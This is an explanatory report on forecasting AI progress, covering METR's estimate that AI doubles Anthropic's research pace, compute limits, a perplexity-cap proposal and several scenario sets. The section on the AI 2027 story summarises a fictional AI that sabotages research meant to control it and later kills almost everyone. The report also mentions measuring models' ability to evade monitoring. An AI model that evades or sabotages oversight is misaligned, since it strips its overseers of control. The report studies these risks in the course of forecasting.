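| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast in the first row was itself a large revision. With Lifland's median values, the model behind *AI 2027* had put a similar but slightly harder milestone in January 2027, and the new model moved it to December 2031. About two of the five added years came from the new model's smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns.

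The April revision followed new test results. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). In August they clarified that their dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already assumed this for the earlier dates without saying so, which makes the rows harder to compare.

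Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree much more about how late an Automated Coder could arrive than about the median date. In August, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its November estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They then compared progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

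| Comparison | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of data and method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. After weighing other evidence, METR settled on about 2, and said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. It also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other things had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work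 through a problem before answering. The larger Mythos models, which dprkay thinks explain part of Anthropic's rise, are another possible cause.

Cotra explains that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growing 13 × 13, or 169-fold, a year. Compute still grows only 2.6-fold, so algorithms have to improve 65-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is about 2.6 times as fast on the same scale. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour. Multiplying it by 2.6 therefore takes 2.6², or nearly seven, times the labour, and more as ideas get harder to find. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

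In METR's simpler model, by contrast, making algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast would take about 90 times the labour with the middle value for *α*, even if ideas did not get harder to find. With the most favourable value in METR's range, it would take 15 times the labour. If METR is right about Anthropic, either labour matters more than the simpler model assumed or AI caused less of the acceleration. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress that might help show which is true, but Anthropic redacted them.

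### The November forecast

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

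| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from discarding every simulation that disagrees with the estimate of 1.7. Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulations agree. Those 40 are the best guide to the future if the model is basically sound, but if it leaves out something important, they may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons, and their later dates mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also got later dates when they required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2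 in May.

The other methods don't depend on the full model, but they depend heavily on one company, Anthropic. For example, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, AI's share comes to about 1.2, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

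### Few data for key parameters

The AI Futures Project says that some of the values in its model rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the most important values is the speed-up from AI, which researchers have struggled to measure. In a randomised trial by METR, early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a follow-up, many programmers refused to work without AI, METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up had probably grown but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

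Surveys are easier to run, but respondents may exaggerate. In METR (2026)'s survey, respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate this effect, gave the lowest answers. The past figures imply that the gain above 1 doubled in about seven months, while the forecast implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. In Kokotajlo's calculation, the first rate puts an Automated Coder in early 2029 and the second in late 2033. These dates are only a rough check, because the value of someone's work isn't the same as coding speed. In a separate review, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

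Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up. They reply that a constant bias can't explain why the reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a reasonable answer if the bias was constant, but enthusiasm for a new model could have increased it.

Testing these models against the past would help, but METR doubts that it can test its simpler model this way, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent attempts to find flaws in such models, as already happens with climate and economic models.

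### The choice of curve

METR objects that the shape of the time-horizon curve has too much influence on the AI Futures Model. In Kokotajlo's version of December 2025, replacing the accelerating curve with steady growth moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. With steady growth at the faster recent rate, the forecast was 2030. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which steady growth would never produce. The speed-up and revenue methods were a more practical answer to METR's objection, since neither needs a time horizon.

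METR's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is around 2032. But it also relies on a curve, which relates effective compute to automation. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% automation takes from 2.7 to 7.5 years across METR's range for *v*, which sets the curve's steepness. METR found that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns also diminish steeply, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

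### Bottlenecks in compute and experiments

AI could supply a company with a million tireless researchers, but they would have to share its computers. How much this matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Economists often describe this with the formula

research output = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *L* is labour, *C* is compute, and a more negative *ρ* means a tighter bottleneck. As *ρ* approaches zero, output becomes the square root of *L* × *C*, which is the case Cotra uses. METR reports that the AI Futures Model's median value is −0.15. The table keeps compute fixed and weights the two inputs equally.

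| Increase in labour | Output if *ρ* = 0 | Output if *ρ* = −0.15 | Output if *ρ* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 46 times | 2.0 times |

If AI made Anthropic's algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast, the last column must be wrong, because output in that column can never more than double. The other two columns are almost the same at ten times the labour but differ enormously at a million times, so Anthropic's recent progress can't show how far AI could speed up research after replacing human researchers.

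In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence counts against the most extreme bottlenecks but doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he is less sure than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

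Lifland answered in December 2025 that a company with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. But he and his colleagues had already included compute for experiments in their model, and in August they added the time it takes to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. That change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson suggests that some of the best algorithms may work only at larger scales. If so, a company would have to wait for bigger data centres to find them, however many AI researchers it had.

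## Estimating upper limits on capability

Limits on AI capability can be temporary or permanent. A company that has to wait for a bigger data centre faces a temporary limit. An example of a permanent one is that no AI system will ever beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, because perfect play guarantees at least a draw. People who predict that AI will "hit a wall" often don't specify which kind they mean. Most such predictions concern inputs, a training method, a task, or the laws of physics and computation.

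| What sets the limit | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Electricity for training a model | Until companies build more or need less |
| Method | A model that only learns to imitate text | Until developers change the method |
| Task | Guessing a fair coin toss | For good, but only for that task |
| Physics and computation | The minimum energy needed to erase a bit | For good |

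### Power, chips, data and money

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each input would allow by 2030. Its central estimates were:

| Input | Largest training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^29 operations |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 |
| Speed of communication between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

The scarcest input sets the limit. On these figures, that input is power, which limits compute to about 10,000 times what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4. The estimates are over two years old and were very uncertain when they were made.

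Limits on training compute may still leave a lot of room for growth. Suppose a company trains its models with 10^26 operations today, 2,000 times less than the power limit allows. If its training compute grows 2.6 times a year, as in METR's simpler model, it would reach the limit in about eight years. A company that already uses more compute would reach it sooner.

Money could be the first limit on compute growth. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, and each dollar buys 40% more compute every year. To multiply its training compute by 2.6 each year, a company would have to multiply its spending by about 1.9. A run would then cost roughly $140 billion after eight years and $1.7 trillion after twelve. Few investors would fund a $1.7 trillion run unless AI was already earning enormous sums, so compute growth will probably slow at some point.

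Slower compute growth wouldn't stop progress, because algorithms would still improve. At the growth rates from the previous section, effective compute grows 13-fold a year if companies keep adding compute and fivefold if they stop. A shortage of compute for experiments could slow algorithmic progress too. A shortage of inputs therefore limits the rate of progress more clearly than it limits the level AI can reach.

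Data seems different, because there is only one internet. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its familiar form for this reason. But the quality of the text matters as well as the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that paired designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

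Some of the gain from data came from better ways of extracting and filtering text, which let developers get more out of the same internet. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models, because Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times less than 10^26. A small model is trained on so little text that its developers can discard all but the best pages, while a large one may need nearly everything.

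### What training on text can teach

Developers measure pretraining by how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 20% after "I really like", its error on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average error over all tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

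In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found that loss followed a simple formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the number of tokens it learns from, and *A* and *B* are constants. Doubling *N* cuts the second term by about 21%. As the model and its data grow without limit, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only *E* remains. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69 for their data. This irreducible error exists because nobody could predict text perfectly. After "my favourite colour is", even the best possible predictor can only give each colour a sensible probability.

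The irreducible error limits how well a model can predict text, but not how much useful skill it can have. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether the model can solve a problem. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and depends on one difficult step. A model that assigns 1% probability to the right token at that step will almost always fail, and one that assigns 90% will usually succeed. If both predict the other 999 tokens equally well, their average losses differ by only 0.0045.

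A model that reached *E* would also be extremely capable. To predict the results section of a scientific paper as well as possible, it would have to work out from the methods section what the experiment probably found, which no human scientist can do across every field.

Real models are far from this ideal, and training by prediction has another weakness. People write down their mistakes, so a model that imitates them well will imitate the mistakes too. If someone asks it for a proof that nobody has found, the most likely continuation may be a failed attempt. Developers therefore follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer that no person has written down.

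### Checkable and open-ended work

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a business plan is wise. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR failed to get useful test designs from AI models, which fits this description.

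The economist Daron Acemoglu sees a stricter limit. He thinks that on tasks without clear criteria for success, AI can only imitate average human behaviour, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

The gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones can keep growing even if neither has a ceiling. This would happen if, for example, AI's time horizon doubled every four months on verifiable tasks and every twelve months on open-ended ones. A ceiling would be more likely if performance on open-ended tasks stopped improving despite serious attempts to train models on them. Developers can already do this training by using ratings from people or other AI systems as the reward. These ratings are less reliable than automated checks, and a model may learn to please the judge instead of doing good work. But they can still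 help, because judging a plan is often easier than writing one.

Uneven progress can also reflect what developers chose to train models to do. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures but not on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. One explanation it offers is that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, developers could probably raise the scores by training models under those conditions.

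In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which the respondents may not have counted as scaling up a current approach. Rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't prove them wrong, and the survey is little help in forecasting what 2026 methods can do.

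### Perfect scores and physical limits

Some tasks have a best possible result. Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices to pay and the amounts on 8 of them are illegible. A system that can only read the invoices can't reliably get more than 99.2% of the payments right, however capable it is. A system that can phone the suppliers could do better, but it would be doing a different task. The limit is permanent for the task as stated, but it may hardly matter to the firm.

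Benchmarks have limits of this kind too. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, even though the models may still be improving quickly.

Physical limits apply to every task. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and signals can't travel between chips faster than light. Some limits are mathematical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

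None of this prevents AI from matching people. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human abilities at that power, and people can't solve Turing's problem either. How far above human ability the physical limits lie depends on the task. A better forecaster still can't predict a coin toss, while a better chemist might find thousands of useful materials that people have missed. For forecasts of the next decade, physical limits are much less informative than the supply of power and chips.

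### Why a trend seldom reveals its ceiling

If a ceiling exists, it might seem that progress should slow down as AI approaches it. Logistic growth, the standard S-shaped curve, has this property. When capability is *C* and the ceiling is *K*, the growth rate is

*r* × (1 − *C*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. In January 2026 the record time horizon was about five hours. Suppose it would double every 131 days without a ceiling.

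| | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in growth rate at 5 hours | 5% | 0.05% |
| Doubling time at 5 hours | 138 days | 131.1 days |
| Time until growth falls to half its original rate | 18 months | 47 months |

Nobody could have detected either reduction in January 2026. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human task times alone can change METR's doubling time by up to 10%. Yet under the lower ceiling AI never completes a typical project of one working month, while under the higher one it can eventually handle projects of several working years.

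By November 2026 the horizon was about 40 hours. A 100-hour ceiling should by then have cut the growth rate by 40% and lengthened the doubling time to about 218 days, but the doubling time had fallen to about 110 days. A 100-hour ceiling now looks unlikely, unless the underlying rate *r* had roughly doubled in the meantime and hidden the slowdown. A ceiling of 10,000 hours would have slowed growth by only 0.4%, so the November result is little evidence for or against it.

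METR rejected curves that level off because it saw no slowdown. That justifies using a simpler curve for the next year or two, but it is weak evidence against a distant ceiling. Progress also doesn't have to follow a logistic curve. A government could stop a training run before progress has slowed, and growth that has slowed for years can speed up again when someone finds a better method.

### Earlier claims of a plateau

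Progress in OpenAI's pretraining slowed for years and then sped up. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

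People who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore largely right about OpenAI. Raschka cites the same data to support his view that pretraining never plateaued, but that view fits 2026 much better than the preceding years. AI as a whole had not stalled. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Companies were getting large gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

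The recent fall in loss may partly be a one-time recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used existing computing capacity. If that is right, the rate of 0.156 a year will slow once OpenAI has caught up. But it would also mean that the original stall came from a problem at OpenAI, not a limit of pretraining.

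The data have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may have distorted the comparison, and it admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Critics also point out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models with downloadable weights gave similar results on web text and on code.

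Others expected the gains from reinforcement learning to run out. In 2025 a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with pretraining in scale, and that if the resulting acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, which would grow to about 8 hours by November 2026 if it doubled every 212 days. The leading models had reached 40 hours by then, roughly 16 months ahead of that trend. This estimate is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the acceleration has lasted longer than the commenter expected.

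### The perplexity proposal

AI companies could also impose a ceiling on themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity to compare models from different developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

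Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. This narrow range corresponds to raising the typical probability that a model gives the correct next token from 49.7% to 50.7%. OpenAI would cross it in about seven weeks at the recent pace, compared with eleven months at the earlier pace. Pachocki also lists an unknown floor among the proposal's problems. Without knowing the irreducible error for OpenAI's code, nobody can tell how much further log-perplexity could fall.

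Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same document equally well, with a total error of 1,000. If one company splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company but allow the first to continue. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead solves this particular problem.

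Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using, and then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still support the proposal because it would slow development now and companies could improve the rules later.

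Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, companies can easily make it look worse than it should, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability score appear in two news reports, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and, in Chinese, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

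| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Ivanov estimated how fast capability rises when perplexity stays the same, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress by less, because companies would have a strong reason to put the compute they saved into reinforcement learning.

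According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wants companies to track not only loss but also a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. METR, for example, estimates the acceleration at Anthropic at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If companies had agreed to stop at 2 times, that estimate couldn't have shown whether Anthropic had crossed the limit.

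## Writing scenarios of AI progress

A scenario describes one way the future could go, in enough detail that readers can consider what they would do if it happened. People write scenarios when they can't defend a single date, or when a date alone wouldn't help them prepare. A finance ministry told to expect human-level AI by 2032 still doesn't know whether to expect more tax revenue from AI companies or more unemployment claims.

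Scenario writers usually choose the uncertainties that matter most, set a capability level for each scenario, check that its parts are consistent with each other, and name the signs that would show it is unfolding. They also have to decide whether to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office built its scenarios. For its first set, in 2023, it consulted more than 70 experts and picked five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense. Such a check would rule out, for example, a world where AI can do very little but runs most companies unsupervised. Thirteen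 combinations were left, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

In the June 2026 update, the office treated job losses separately from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without cutting jobs. The five new scenarios share three capability levels.

| AI in 2030 | Scenario | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, little growth, job losses in certain sectors |
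| Same | Open Frontier | Significant adoption, modest growth, considerable job losses, many harms that security measures fail to contain |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most work, many new roles, an economic boom |
| Same | Transformation Economy | AI does most tasks without people, widespread job losses, profits go mainly abroad |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Substantial growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from AI that doesn't act as intended |

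Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume equally capable AI, so an official who expects slow progress still has to prepare for two quite different job markets. Only one scenario covers the highest level of capability, and it goes badly, so the set doesn't help someone who expects very capable AI think about how it might go well.

All five scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them. They are therefore conditional on no such action, and the government might prevent some of the harms they describe.

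### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their scenarios differ only in how AI itself progresses. To write them, the team reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, using information up to October 2025.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
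|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with frequent reliability problems | Detailed instructions, context and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks, and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that might take a month | Overall direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks; robots do complex work in many industries but mostly still lag people | Collaboration where necessary |

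Hobbs and colleagues also score nine abilities, such as language and physical manipulation, from 1 to 5 in each scenario, and add eight variants. One variant of continued progress, "Digital Only AI", lets readers expect fast progress in software without assuming equally fast progress in robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios don't give readers that option.

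The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted agreed that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios. A year later, the leading models' time horizon on software tasks was about 40 hours at a 50% success rate, which is close to the 2030 level for slow progress. A working month is about two doublings further, and if each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there around the middle of 2027. This comparison makes AI look more capable than it is, because the OECD's scenarios cover many kinds of work and an employer would want far more than 50% reliability. Even so, the scenarios' names have become misleading, and planners should choose a scenario by the capability level it describes. If progress stopped completely in 2027, for example, AI would stay well above the level Hobbs and colleagues describe under "stalls".

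The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* says the trajectories contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hobbs and colleagues also thank that report's writing team for its input. If both documents describe the same range of futures, they are therefore not independent evidence for it.

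### One story in detail

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) tells a single story that splits into two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the events, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

| Date in the story | What happens |
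|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | AI makes them improve three times as fast |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all programming, and China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| End of 2027 | AI surpasses all people at all tasks |
| 2028 | Robots build more robots |

During 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. The AI designs successors that share its own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design. The design works, though nobody had time to confirm beforehand that it would.

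The group wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 readers. For the period up to the end of 2026, it mostly extended trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, events in the story depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. The group thought these events could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the story's 2027 developments could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

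The AI Futures Project says its goal is predictive accuracy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland adds that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. A concrete story gives critics something to disagree with, and he hoped it would also feel more real to readers than an abstract argument.

The year 2027 was roughly the group's most likely single year, or mode, for the arrival of superhuman AI. Many readers took it as the median, the date by which the group thought superhuman AI was more likely than not. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give medians ranging from 2028 to 2035. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

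A scenario built from the most likely event at each point would also have too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome would never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97^33, or 63%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises, though he knows critics would have mocked any particular one.

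Detail also makes a scenario hard to update. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started writing, and by publication it had moved later. According to Lifland, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the group made few changes. But they also learned from writing out the details. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which OpenBrain slows down for more than two or three months, and couldn't find a version of world politics that allowed it and seemed realistic.

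### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough numbers to check against real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of real-world progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, where 100% means exactly on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
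| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, giving equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, which they consider less informative than measures of capability. They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

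They used the pace to work out new dates for the story. Its most dramatic events run from January to December 2027, or about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may be because they dropped older predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been far too high. They thought the story was right about the growth of automated programming in early 2026. But it was mostly wrong about the middle of the year, when China was supposed to merge its AI projects and give them most of its new chips. At 75% of the story's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early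 2028.

A reader objected in a comment, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, that predictions about mid-2025 made that spring deserve little credit. That is fair, though it applies less to the predictions for 2026. A bigger weakness is that all the predictions graded so far come from the part of the story that mostly extends existing trends. Good grades on those are weak evidence of whether AI will speed up AI research as dramatically in 2027 as the story predicts.

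In the story, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's November estimate is that AI speeds up overall progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which implies that algorithms there improve about 2.1 times as fast. If that very uncertain estimate is right, real progress may have caught up with the story on this measure.

### Signs that one scenario is unfolding

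Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments track five things: how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it does, how much it raises productivity, how much companies spend on training, and how good it is at tasks that matter for national security, such as hacking. Each measure is meant to help settle a particular dispute. For instance, if companies spent ten times as much on training and their models hardly improved, that would be evidence for scenarios in which progress slows.

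They warn against treating such signs as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to stay difficult for years, and none of these events changed policy dramatically on its own. People also argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. A government can still promise in advance to review its plans when a threshold is crossed, which is easier to keep than a promise to take a specific action.

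It also helps to know how much a sign should change a forecast. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested questions about this on 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and on 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years to the start of 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period.

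| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
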